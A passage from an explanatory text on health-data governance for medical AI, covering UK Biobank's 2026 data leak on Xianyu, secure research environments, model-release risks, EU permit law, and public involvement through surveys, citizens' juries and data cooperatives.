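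Some harms appear only after a model is released, when the patients, the scanners or the doctors' habits change. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use are biased. Monitoring at a single clinic is also slow. If it screens 5,000 Black women a year, it will see about 30 cancers among them, so collecting 290 will take almost ten years. A safer plan is to combine results from every clinic that uses the model, name a person who must review them each year, and agree beforehand how large a gap would make the clinics stop using it.

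## Controlling who gets the data and what leaves

An ethics committee can approve a project without having any power over the files. For many large health datasets, a data access committee, acting for the organisation that holds the data, decides who may open the files, on which computers, and what users may take away.

Many British data holders organise their controls under the Five Safes: safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs. The framework grew out of a model that the UK's Office for National Statistics published in 2003. A team that wants a hospital's 200,000 mammograms would encounter the controls in roughly this order.

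| Step | What happens | Five Safes heading | Belmont duty it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The team states its purpose and the data it needs | Projects, data | Beneficence: the benefit must justify the risk |
| Data access committee | The committee checks the applicants and decides | Projects, people | Justice: applicants compete on the same terms, and the public gains |
| Contract | The team's institution promises to keep to the approved use | People | Respect for persons: researchers keep the promises made to patients |
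| Secure research environment | Researchers analyse the data without taking copies | Settings | Beneficence: do not harm |
| Output check | Someone inspects each file before it leaves | Outputs | Beneficence: do not harm |
| Audit | The data holder checks what the researchers did | People, settings | Respect for persons: patients can get truthful answers |
| Sanctions | The data holder or a regulator penalises misuse | People | Justice: patients do not bear the whole cost of misuse |

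### From application to output check

To apply for UK Biobank data, an institution must have a record of health research and must not operate from a country under UK, US or EU sanctions (UK Biobank Oversight Committee, 2026). Staff check that each researcher belongs to a recognised organisation. The research team describes its research, confirms that it is in the public interest, and agrees to publish the findings and return the results. Ethox, an ethics centre in Oxford, reviews applications, and the access committee can refer some to an ethics group or a panel of participants.

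Researchers using UK Biobank data don't need separate ethics approval, because UK Biobank's general approval covers their work. The access decision may therefore be the only time anyone outside the team considers the ethics of a project.

An access committee can also limit how much data a team gets. In its early years, UK Biobank supplied specific datasets for a question the team had stated in advance. From 2016 it also supplied broader datasets for exploratory work. Broader datasets suit machine learning, but a stolen copy exposes more about each person. For the mammogram project, the committee could supply the year of birth instead of the full date, withhold postcodes, and include ethnicity so that the team can test whether the model makes more errors for some ethnic groups than others.

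UK Biobank's standard contract lasts three years, limits the institution to the approved research, forbids it to sell the data or pass them on, and requires it to delete any copies at the end. For many years, researchers downloaded the data to their own computers, where UK Biobank could not see how they used the data.

In a secure research environment, the data stay on the holder's system. Researchers log in, write code and see results, but can't copy the records to a laptop. A careful operator also controls uploads, because someone who brings in a list of names and birth dates could match it to the records without taking any data out.

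Researchers still need to take their results away, so a checker inspects the files at what operators call an airlock. Small counts are the usual concern. UK Biobank tells researchers to suppress very small numbers and round others. The checker also has to compare files. Suppose one table shows 14 women with cancer at a clinic, and another shows 13 after leaving out a nearby village. Neither count looks dangerous, but subtracting one from the other reveals that exactly one woman from the village has cancer.

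### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026, UK Biobank learned from an anonymous email that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that seemed relevant. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone can download, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. Ian Murray, a British minister, told Parliament that at least one appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, according to heise online's *UK Biobank health data offered on Alibaba*. The records had no names or addresses. They could include gender, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measures from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026).

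The Next Web's headline, *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*, overstated what had leaked. The later investigation found that the sellers had exported tables. UK Biobank had never allowed anyone to download the whole genome sequences.

UK Biobank's analysts traced the data by matching the participant codes in them to particular research projects. The UK Biobank Oversight Committee reported the results.

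| Listing | Source of the data | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the anonymous researcher | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered them for sale |
| Protein measures | A screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset matched one at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Nobody has explained how the screenshot came to be in the listing |
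| Health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered used a researcher's account, exported the data and offered them for sale |

First reports described three academic institutions with approved access, but by June UK Biobank had banned four: Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang, its partner the China-Japan Union Hospital, and Tongji. In two of the three listings, UK Biobank had never approved the person who took the data, so the common description of the case, that approved researchers broke their contract, is only partly right. UK Biobank had checked the people it approved, but those checks couldn't show who was actually using the system.

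These findings depend heavily on what the hospitals told UK Biobank, which had little means of verifying it. The belief that nobody bought the data is also uncertain, because Xianyu only advertises goods and sellers deliver files by other routes. A company working for UK Biobank obtained an extract from the Tongji listing. Alibaba removed the listings quickly, but someone may already have received a copy.

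### How the records got out

The data left through UK Biobank's Research Analysis Platform, which was meant to keep them in. The platform opened to all researchers in 2021, and from mid-2024 UK Biobank required nearly all of them to use it. It blocked downloads of the original data files but let researchers export files they had made themselves, because they needed their results for publication. Nobody checked those files before export, so a user could alter a table of participants slightly, save it as a result and download it. UK Biobank relied only on a policy, backed by training, to prevent this.

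UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, but its own account shows that the labels guarantee little. For safe settings it cited a contract with strict security terms, and for safe outputs it cited a review of researchers' publications. A month before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had identified two real gaps: the platform seemed to have no output checking, and nobody independent had assessed it against the framework.

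Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers had already posted participants' data along with it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. The Guardian then found one volunteer's diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank points out that this volunteer cooperated, and says it knows of nobody who has been identified against their will in 14 years. That is reassuring, but UK Biobank may not know of every case, because someone who quietly identified a neighbour would have no reason to report it.

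UK Biobank had already agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 that GP records would not go onto its platform without an airlock. NHS England had therefore secured a protection for the GP records that the data already on the platform did not have. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) notes that the government approved researchers' access to the GP records in February 2026.

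### Suspension and reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, the day the minister told Parliament. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, the chief executive promised participants that UK Biobank would strictly limit the size of exported files and monitor exports daily.

A size limit can stop someone from taking all the data at once, but a limit low enough to block a small table of individual records may also block legitimate results. For example, a table with 20 short entries for each of 500,000 people might take up 50 megabytes, while a file of results for 10 million genetic variants, with no individual records, could easily be ten times as large.

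The plan soon became stricter. The UK Biobank Oversight Committee reported in June that the platform would stay closed until someone could check outputs, and made nine recommendations, including a dedicated security team, an outside security review, audits of deleted data and new research on the risk of re-identification. Three of the committee's five members were trustees, the other two already sat on a UK Biobank committee, and the charity's general counsel was its secretary, so BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* is generous in calling it independent. However, the committee did hire an outside risk expert and publish findings that embarrassed the charity, including that UK Biobank might never have noticed the listings without the tip-off.

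Collins then announced a phased reopening from September in *UKB-RAP* (2026). Researchers would at first be unable to download any results, limited manual checks would follow later in the year, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. The reopening did not happen in September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements. In mid-November, the phased reopening still needed approval from the government and the national bodies that control the health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session on 16 December about the reopening and what they could take off the platform.

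### Why a contract is not enough

Contracts served UK Biobank well for a long time. The software behind today's secure environments was not available in 2012, and sharing under contract let thousands of teams work on the data. The contract also gave UK Biobank grounds to ban the hospitals and demand that they delete the data.

But a contract works mainly by deterring people, and it has to deter everyone. In April, UK Biobank wrote to 28,582 researchers about the suspension. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the data in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9999^28,582, or about 94%. More careful vetting could lower each person's risk, but with so many users it would have to be extremely good. The person who breaks the rules may also never have agreed to them, as with the postgraduate at Second Xiangya.

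Contracts are even less effective at getting data back. UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download its data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted the data when their agreements ended. Most have probably neglected the paperwork, but UK Biobank can't tell which ones, and even a signed confirmation doesn't prove that no copy remains.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight should continue after the initial review, in proportion to the risk. Technical measures such as activity logs need an institution accountable for later use of the data, and the public needs to be told what happens. The argument seems right, and continuing oversight fits the Belmont Report better than a single decision does, because the duty not to harm continues after a committee approves a project.

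Much of the work of continuing oversight can be light, although one objection is that it treats honest scientists as suspects and takes time from busy people. For the mammogram project, the hospital could confirm every six months that each account still belongs to the person who uses it, have software flag unusual exports, search public code sites for its data, and ask for a new approval if the team changes its purpose. Someone also needs to read the logs in time for them to be useful. UK Biobank's platform provider watched for suspicious activity only after the event, and its alerts did not uncover the three listings.

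Sanctions often punish people who did nothing wrong, which raises a question of justice. Second Xiangya must close all its UK Biobank projects, including those with no connection to the postgraduate. The defence is that only the institution can supervise its staff, and it will do so more carefully if everyone there could lose access. That argument is persuasive for a hospital but less so for a whole country. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China and five other countries from its controlled-access data. Such a rule excludes many honest researchers, and UK Biobank presumes that the person who reported the first listing was a researcher in China. The UK regulator is separately investigating whether an individual committed a crime, which is a more targeted response if investigators can reach that person.

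### Releasing a trained model

A checker can read every number in a table of results, but reading the parameters of a mammogram model would reveal nothing. There might be 25 million of them, and none corresponds to a particular woman. The model may still retain traces of individual records, as the leakage tests described earlier show. The UK Biobank Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data, and wants an urgent review.

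Some kinds of model contain patient records by design. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by finding the most similar earlier patients, so the model file includes those patients' data.

A dishonest researcher could also use a model to take data out secretly. Congzheng Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2017 that someone can hide training data in a model's parameters with little effect on its accuracy. In a model with 25 million parameters of 32 bits each, the last 8 bits of each parameter barely affect the predictions. Together, those bits could hold 25 megabytes, or 50 characters about each of 500,000 people. The operator can erase data hidden this way by storing the parameters less precisely, but the three researchers also found methods that alter the training itself. It is safer for the operator's staff to inspect the training code and run it themselves.

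medConfidential thinks large models should stay inside. Researchers should test them in the secure environment and release only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which showed that the steroid dexamethasone helped some COVID-19 patients. Doctors could read that result, question it and act on it without receiving any patient's data.

This works well when a researcher can put the finding into words, but badly for a mammogram model, because what it has learned about the appearance of early cancer is in its parameters and can't be put into words. If the model can never leave, other clinics can't run it on their own computers, and outside researchers will find it harder to test. MASAI's benefits came from software that had left the place where its developers trained it.

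Under a March 2025 NIH policy, researchers with access to its controlled human genomic data may train generative models for their approved projects. They may not share the models or their parameters outside those projects, or keep them when the projects end. NIH was concerned that such models could reveal their training data. Strict rules make sense for genomes, which stay the same for life and reveal information about relatives. But the policy also prevents other laboratories from checking or improving a model unless they obtain the data and train it again. Singling out generative models is also imperfect, because models that only classify can leak training data too.

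Another approach is to keep the model inside and let outsiders query it. A clinic uploads a mammogram and receives a probability. The operator can limit the number of queries and cut off anyone who seems to be attacking the model, which is impossible once the parameters are public. But somebody has to pay for the service for as long as clinics depend on it, and the clinics have to send their patients' scans to the operator.

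In 2022, a British project called GRAIMATTER, led by Emily Jefferson, recommended ways to check models before they leave secure environments. Researchers should say at the start that they intend to release a model, so that staff can advise on safer methods, and staff should attack the finished model to see what it reveals. This approach seems best for a model with a narrow task. The mammogram classifier could leave if the attacks fail and the receiving clinics sign an agreement not to attack it. A large model that generates patient histories, such as Foresight, could reveal a record in many more ways, and passing today's tests is weaker evidence that it will withstand next year's attacks. Keeping such a model inside is more reasonable, at least until the tests improve. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre similarly urged UK Biobank to repeat its planned study of re-identification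 as AI models advance.

### A permit system in European law

UK Biobank's rules come mostly from its own policies and contracts, whereas the European Union has put its system into law. The European Health Data Space Regulation entered into force in March 2025 and requires every member state to set up at least one health data access body. Hospitals, registries and many companies that hold health data must describe their datasets in a catalogue and supply the data when an access body grants a permit.

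If the mammogram team applied for a permit, it would state its purpose, list the data it needs and explain its safeguards. It would get anonymised data unless it could show that it needs pseudonymised data. It probably could, because it has to link scans to later biopsies. The access body normally has three months to decide and can take three more. It then provides the data in a secure environment, from which the team may download only non-personal data. A permit lasts up to ten years, and the team must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

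The permitted purposes include scientific research, statistics, public health, teaching and better care. Research explicitly covers training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices. The law forbids using the data to:

- make decisions that harm a person or a group, such as refusing a job, a loan or insurance
- advertise or market products
- develop harmful products, such as tobacco, weapons or anything designed to be addictive

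The mention of groups is important, because it covers people who were never in the dataset, whose interests US ethics review largely leaves out.

People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds. Opting out does not affect permits that the access body has already granted. A country may also pass a law that lets public bodies override an opt-out for certain important purposes, such as responding to a health emergency.

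Under the Regulation as adopted, most rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for genomic data, clinical trials and research cohorts apply two years later. Access bodies will be able to exclude users for up to five years, and fines for the most serious breaches, such as re-identifying patients, can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

A legal permit system improves on UK Biobank's arrangement because a company can't negotiate its way around a banned purpose, and a regulator can fine an organisation that wouldn't much mind losing access. However, the Regulation doesn't settle what to do with a trained model. If users may take out only non-personal data, the access body has to decide whether the model contains personal data, and 27 countries may decide differently. Inoue also warns that shared legal rules need practical accountability for what happens to data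 later. A permit is granted before the data is used, so someone with a borrowed login could get around it as easily as they could under UK Biobank's arrangement.

### Secure environments in England

England relies more on policy. Since 2022 the government has wanted secure data environments to become the normal way for researchers to use NHS data. NHS England runs a national environment, and regional ones hold more detailed records from local hospitals. These can include scans and notes that national collections lack, but a team that wants data from several regions may have to deal with different staff and forms in each.

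The Health Data Research Service (HDRS) is meant to fix this by giving researchers a single point of access. The government and the charity Wellcome announced it in April 2025 with up to £600 million in funding. In December 2026 the service announced £7.2 million for eleven projects using NHS data (HDRS, *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments*, 2026).

Having a single service decide who gets the data should save researchers months, but it also concentrates power. If the service wrongly refuses a project, the team has nowhere else to apply, and if it approves a bad one, the mistake may affect the whole country. Separate committees would probably disagree more often, which slows decisions but sometimes reveals a problem.

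The rules for these environments are still developing. After the Xianyu listings, the minister promised new guidance on controlling research data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). In July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out expectations for giving approved users access to genomes. Guidance is quicker to change than an EU regulation, which helps when attacks improve, but also makes it easier for a later government to weaken it.

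### Who pays for the controls

Delay is the most visible harm. UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform to return in early May, and more than six months later they were still waiting. The closure stopped analyses midway, and researchers reported missing thesis deadlines and being at risk of missing funding milestones. UK Biobank extended every project by six months, but that doesn't help a doctoral student whose own funding has run out. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) put the next release of new data in the first half of 2027.

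Checking is also expensive. UK Biobank estimates that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. At £50,000 each, that would cost more than £4 million a year. Automated checks should be cheaper, but they will make mistakes, so people will still have to examine the doubtful files. An airlock installed in 2024 would also have cost money, but it might have prevented most of the disruption of 2026.

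These controls are likely to be hardest on small and poorer teams. A team that downloads data can use a computer it already owns, whereas a secure environment usually charges for computing time. Training a model for two weeks on eight rented processors at $3 an hour each would cost about $8,000, a trivial amount for a large company but possibly more than a hospital in Malawi can afford. Paperwork also takes up a larger share of a small team's time, because a team of three has to complete much the same forms and training as a team of fifty.

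A team can also lose access through no fault of its own. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, access depends on the whole institution's compliance, including proof that finished projects have deleted their data. A careful researcher may therefore have to wait because a former colleague never submitted that proof.

Data holders can reduce this unfairness without relaxing security. The EU Regulation lets countries charge lower fees to university researchers and very small companies, and Wellcome has paid for computing credits on UK Biobank's platform. An access committee could publish how long it takes to decide and how often it refuses, broken down by the applicant's country and type of organisation. If small teams withdraw or fail far more often than large ones, the committee will have a reason to investigate its process.

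## Giving the public and affected groups a say

A woman who dislikes her hospital's deal with a software company may be able to withdraw her own mammogram, but the company still gets the other 199,999, and the region's clinics may still use the finished model on her. Whether to share the archive, and on what terms, is a single decision that affects everyone in the region, and consent forms don't give anyone a say in it.

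McCoy, Allen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ethical Responsibilities for Companies That Process Personal Data* that disclosing data is rarely a purely personal decision, because one person's data can reveal things about relatives or others who share a trait. They also think relying on consent tends to strengthen companies, because the company writes the terms and people can only accept them or go without the service.

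Expert review doesn't fill this gap. Experts can estimate how many cancers a model will miss, but whether a region should let a company profit from its scans in return for faster screening depends on what people there value. WHO notes that data access committees may fail to foresee harm to groups, and ethics committees often lack information from the communities a project will affect. The Belmont Report is little help because none of its three applications gives a community a vote.

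### What people say they want

*Giving something back* (Stockdale, Cassell and Ford, 2019) reviewed 20 British and Irish studies of what people think about using patient data for research. In four surveys, between 69% and 83% of people were willing to share their data with researchers, but very few people supported sharing without conditions. They wanted to know whether an organisation could keep their data safe and why it wanted the data. In one study, 71% doubted that the NHS could keep electronic records secure, but more than half of them still supported a national record system.

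People worried more about motives when companies were involved. In one survey, support for commercial access rose from 54% to 61% when the question mentioned possible new treatments. Only 49% accepted sharing with companies without any safeguards, compared with 56% to 64% when the question described one. No safeguard did much better than the others. People may be responding to being reassured at all, which is worrying because a weak safeguard could then win them over as easily as a strong one.

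Research on AI has found similar attitudes. Melissa McCradden and colleagues reported in 2020 that members of the public in Ontario focus groups conditionally supported using health data for AI research, with reservations about privacy and commercial motives. For a larger Canadian study, *Perspectives on Using Artificial Intelligence to Derive Social Determinants of Health Data*, researchers interviewed 195 people in four provinces about software that would search medical records for facts about patients' social circumstances. People expected the software to make this information easier to obtain, but some distrusted both AI and public systems.

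For *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026) held eight online focus groups with 41 people in the UK and described three projects to them. Participants were most comfortable with a university cancer study that needed a limited set of data, and less comfortable with a general research database. They were most cautious about a project that involved children's data, transfers abroad and a company. Many still accepted companies' involvement on practical grounds, and one participant said, "I don't have concerns about companies making money as long as patients benefit".

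The preference for a narrow purpose creates a difficulty for machine learning. A model like Foresight needs broad data and has no single use, so it resembles the projects that made people uneasy. Some participants recognized this difficulty, since they also believed that AI works better with large, varied datasets.

Understanding Patient Data, a British programme that studies attitudes to health data, drew on more than 100 UK sources for *A State of the Nation* (2026). People consistently wanted a clear public benefit, organisations they could trust, visible rules with someone accountable, and real influence over decisions, though they didn't expect to decide about every use. In a 2020 survey of about 2,000 people, 74% thought the public should be involved in decisions about NHS data. People cared more about knowing who decides and who gains than about keeping companies out altogether.

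### How far to trust the answers

Small changes in a survey question can produce very different results. In 2024, 83% of people told NHS England that they trusted the NHS to keep patient data secure. In May 2026, 52% told Understanding Patient Data that they were confident in the NHS's protections. The later survey offered an "unsure" option, which 27% chose, and about a fifth of people gave a negative answer in each survey. Most of the gap between 83% and 52% therefore comes from the change in the question rather than a fall in trust, although Understanding Patient Data's own figure did drop from 58% to 52% in ten months.

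Support for AI varies in the same way. Digital Health's *Most people open to sharing health data to develop AI* (2024) reports a Health Foundation survey of more than 7,000 people in which 75% would share at least some of their data to develop AI for the NHS. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that only 35% of 1,279 people surveyed in May 2026 supported using patient data to develop AI and digital tools. Both figures can be accurate, because a person may be willing to share some data, such as an eye test, without supporting the use of patient data for AI in general.

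In the 2026 survey, 43% of the people who remembered news stories about UK Biobank said the stories had made them more supportive of using patient data. This is hard to take at face value, because much of that news was about someone offering volunteers' records for sale. It seems more likely that many people were restating a general opinion than that a data breach made them more supportive.

People also know little about the subject. In a 2023 Health Foundation survey, 61% said they knew very little or nothing about how the NHS uses data. In the 2026 survey, 27% thought they had opted out of sharing their data, while the official rate for England's national opt-out was under 6%. There are other ways to opt out, but they probably don't explain all of this gap. These surveys can show which uses would alarm people, but they are a poor way to settle detailed policy.

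### Citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a way to find out what people would think if they knew more. The organisers choose a small group by lottery, give them evidence, let them question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations.

The University of Wollongong's *NSW Data Sharing Jury* describes a citizens' jury held in March 2026, in which 30 residents of New South Wales considered how the state's health service should share data with other organisations. The organisers invited about 6,000 households and chose from those who replied, balancing the jury by age, gender, ancestry, education, location and health. The jurors spent 11 hours online and 19.5 hours in person. They had to say which organisations should get data, what consent each kind of sharing needs, who should pay and who should benefit. The health service has promised to publish their recommendations with its response,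 but it doesn't have to follow them.

Earlier juries in Australia supported sharing health data. *Placing conditions on sharing general practice data for research* reports that two juries of 20 people, in Sydney and Melbourne, worked for 36 hours in 2023 and accepted the research use of GP data in principle. The Sydney jury made 24 recommendations and the Melbourne jury made 19, on matters such as consent, security and costs. In *Sharing administrative health data with private industry* (2021), all but one of the jurors on two juries accepted sharing government health data with companies if the purpose clearly served the public.

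An Irish citizens' jury directly considered the use of health data to train AI. Its 24 members met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Citizens’ jury calls for regulation in AI for healhcare* (2025). Silicon Republic's *Citizens’ jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland* reports that the jurors supported enrolling people's health data automatically to train AI, provided that patients receive clear information and can opt out. Each recommendation needed 80% of the votes, but Participedia explains that "Live with it" counted as a vote in favour. A proposal could therefore pass even if no one strongly supported it, which is a reasonable way to find terms that most people can tolerate.

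Juries seem to support commercial use much more than survey respondents do. In the 2026 British survey, only 35% backed NHS partnerships with technology companies. One explanation is that people change their minds when they learn more. Stockdale and colleagues describe a study in which several reluctant participants accepted the use of data without consent after a talk on how requiring consent can bias results. But people who agree to spend 36 hours on health data may have been more favourable from the start, and whoever chooses the experts can influence the outcome.

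In New South Wales, the health ministry commissioned the jury, and two ministry officials sat on the 12-member group that reviewed the evidence. The group also included patient organisations and a specialist in Indigenous data governance, which made one-sided evidence less likely. Organisers could test for bias by running two juries with different experts and comparing the results.

### Sharing control of the data

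A jury usually gives advice once. Other arrangements give patients or communities a lasting role, with different amounts of power.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whom the decision binds | How it is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on an access committee | The committee, or the data holder on its advice | Teams that apply for data | Refusal of access, and contracts |
| Citizens' jury | The public body that commissioned it | Nobody, unless that body commits itself beforehand | Public pressure |
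| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each | The cooperative and the researchers it admits | The cooperative's own rules, and contracts |
| Data trust | Trustees | The trustees, and researchers they admit | Courts, if trustees neglect their duty |
| Indigenous control | A nation or a body it appoints | Researchers who sign its agreement | Refusal of access, contracts and sometimes law |

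Putting patients on an access committee is the easiest change for a hospital to make. PIONEER, a collection of emergency care records based in Birmingham, England, sends every data request to its Data Trust Committee, a group of members of the public who advise on whether to support the request before anyone gets a licence. If a committee has only two patients among twelve experts, the patients can ask good questions but can't block a request. McCoy and colleagues cite a stronger proposal by Glenn Cohen and Michelle Mello, under which patients of the health system would hold at least half the seats when companies ask for its data.

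The effects of public involvement in the UK are hard to judge. Understanding Patient Data found plenty of activity but little evaluation of what it changes, and organisations often repeat one another's consultations. A committee could provide better evidence by publishing each request that it changed or refused after its patient members objected.

A data cooperative stores data for its members, who decide together how researchers may use them. MIDATA, founded in Switzerland in 2015, lets people keep health data in a personal account and choose which studies to join, and account holders can become voting members. In one study it hosted, people with pollen allergies recorded their symptoms on an app. Members have real control, but a cooperative holds data only from people who sign up. It would probably never assemble 200,000 mammograms, and its members would differ from other patients, much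 as UK Biobank's volunteers do.

In a data trust, trustees manage rights over the data and have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people the data describe. In 2019 Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that people choose among several trusts, so that a cautious patient could join a stricter one than a patient keen to share data. Working examples are scarce. In 2022 a British programme, the Data Trusts Initiative, funded three pilots, one of which explored whether a trust could win over patients who had opted out of sharing their GP records. That pilot only studied the idea, and PIONEER's committee, despite its name, is not a trust in this legal sense. Trusts therefore do not yet have a record that would justify putting them in charge of a national archive.

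### Indigenous control and the CARE principles

Some peoples claim authority over data about them as a group, partly because of cases like that of the Havasupai. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles:

- collective benefit: the people the data describe should gain from their use
- authority to control: Indigenous peoples should govern data about them
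- responsibility: those who use the data should show how they support the people concerned
- ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first throughout

The network meant them to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four conditions even if the people whose data it contains have no say over who reuses it.

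An agreement in Ontario has shown that a community can control research on its records without stopping that research. The Chiefs of Ontario, who represent First Nations in the province, signed the agreement in 2012 with ICES, a research institute that holds the province's health records. First Nations representatives review proposals to study their people with these data, and the two organisations have published joint research on diabetes, a disease the communities wanted to understand. The agreement follows principles that WHO lists as ownership, control, access and possession.

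Machine learning may weaken this kind of control. A study of diabetes among First Nations people clearly needs their approval. A model trained on every patient in Ontario would use the same records, but its developers might not think to ask for approval because they might never label anyone as First Nations. If an agreement covers only studies about First Nations people, it could miss such a model even though the model will be used on them.

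Group control can also conflict with individual choice. WHO reports that under Māori principles, collective rights will sometimes prevail over individual rights. Suppose a woman with a rare cancer wants researchers to use her records, but her nation has refused the project. The Commission's principle of respect for persons supports her choice. The nation can respond that her data also reveal something about her relatives, who did not volunteer. This argument is strong for a genetic study of the nation's origins but weak for a model that analyses her mammogram, so an agreement should specify which uses need the group's approval and which need only hers.

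### Sharing the benefits

Patients who accept commercial use of their data usually want the public to get something in return. A hospital can charge companies a fee, take shares in them, ask for free or cheaper products, or require them to pay part of their revenue into the health service.

Paying each patient is the least promising method. If a company paid £1 million for 200,000 women's scans, each woman would get £5. WHO warns that such payments may weaken privacy and autonomy for relatively little money. Winkler and colleagues also doubt that patients have a right to a share of the profits. They consider two of the Belmont Report's formulas, distribution by effort and by contribution. Patients make almost no extra effort when researchers reuse their records, and each record contributes very little to a product that takes years of work. Public funding of patients' care is a better argument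 for returning the benefit to the public.

Moorfields Eye Hospital's agreement with DeepMind included a return of this kind. If the model for reading eye scans passed clinical trials and became available for general use, Moorfields could use it free of charge for five years at all 30 of its hospitals and clinics, which served about 300,000 patients a year. The hospital also kept the cleaned and labelled dataset and could use it for other research. The dataset was useful immediately, while the free licence would have no value until somebody turned the model into an approved product. But the licence covered only Moorfields' patients, so people elsewhere who had paid taxes for the same health service would have had to wait or pay.

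Accepting shares is riskier. Sensyne Health, a British company that analysed patient data, gave shares to several NHS trusts and promised them part of the revenue from any discoveries. It joined the London stock market in 2018, nearly ran out of money in early 2022 and left the market later that year, after its shares lost most of their value. The trusts had not paid cash for their shares, so they lost less than ordinary investors. A hospital that owns part of a company also has a reason to keep approving its requests for data.

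That conflict of interest can also be personal. McCoy and colleagues give the example of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, which licensed images of patients' tissue, without open bidding, to a start-up in which several of the hospital's leaders had a financial stake. McCoy and colleagues call this exploitation, which they think can occur even when both sides gain and agree.

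Some critics of these deals object that hospitals are selling patients' data at all, and others that they are selling it too cheaply. A hospital can partly answer the first objection by charging for supervised access and never giving a company control of the data. However, the company still makes money from illness, and a patient who objects to that will object whether the contract is called a sale or a licence. A higher price would not address her objection either, so she needs to be able to opt out.

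The complaint about low prices is hard to assess because nobody knows beforehand what a dataset will earn. A 2% royalty would bring a hospital £2 million if the model earned £100 million but nothing if it never sold, so an advance fee of £1 million could turn out to be the worse or the better choice. A small fee to cover costs plus a modest royalty seems a sensible compromise. The money should go to a fund that the access committee doesn't control, so that the people judging a project gain nothing by approving it.

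### What companies would owe

Many companies collect health data themselves, through apps or genetic tests, so no hospital is there to bargain with them. McCoy and colleagues propose duties for any company that processes personal data. They keep three principles close to Belmont's, on harm, fairness and autonomy, and add transparency, accountability and inclusion. They think that the Belmont principles still work but that some applications, such as individual consent, suit this kind of data badly. They turn the six principles into five instructions:

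- collect and keep as little personal data as possible
- offer people fewer but more meaningful choices
- explain data use in a short statement that people can understand, and publish the full policy for regulators
- assess the effects on society, including on disadvantaged groups
- give the people affected a real say, for example through a standing committee

A company that built the mammogram model would have to delete scans it no longer needed. It would also have to stop low-value uses such as advertising, rather than leave women to find and refuse them. Before selling the model, it would check for unequal error rates, and women who attend screening would help with that check.

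Companies have some reason to comply voluntarily, since a scandal can drive away customers and may bring stricter laws. McCoy and colleagues accept that this isn't enough and want their framework to inform legislation. They mention the genetic testing company 23andMe as a success for opt-in consent, because 80% of its customers had agreed to research, but its later bankruptcy supports the case for legislation. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a non-profit led by its co-founder bought the business, including the data, for $305 million. The buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policies, but customers had no vote on who would hold their DNA data. A company can't guarantee how a future owner will behave, so a duty of this kind needs to bind the next owner by law.

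In 2022, Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues proposed a wider approach called data solidarity. They would judge a use of data by its public value, meaning its likely benefits weighed against its risks and who receives each, instead of by the type of data or whether a company is involved. They argue that governments should make valuable uses easier and forbid those with high risks and little benefit, and that companies that profit from people's data should return part of the profit to the public.

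Their most distinctive idea is a fund for people harmed by data use, including people who can't prove that anyone broke the law. A woman who loses a job after her diagnosis leaks may never find out which of five datasets it came from, and so have nobody to sue. Winkler and colleagues find the idea convincing but point out that somebody would still have to decide whether data use caused the harm. A fund could accept weaker evidence than a court and pay smaller sums. The rest of the scheme depends on judgments of public value, which can be as flexible as England's public-benefit test.

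### Who speaks for the public

One objection to all these arrangements is that the participants are not typical. Patients who join panels tend to have spare time and strong views. In Kuo and colleagues' focus groups, 25 of the 41 participants had a degree, 30 had a long-term illness, and all needed English and an internet connection to take part. People who fear that a hospital will share data with the police or immigration officials may avoid such meetings.

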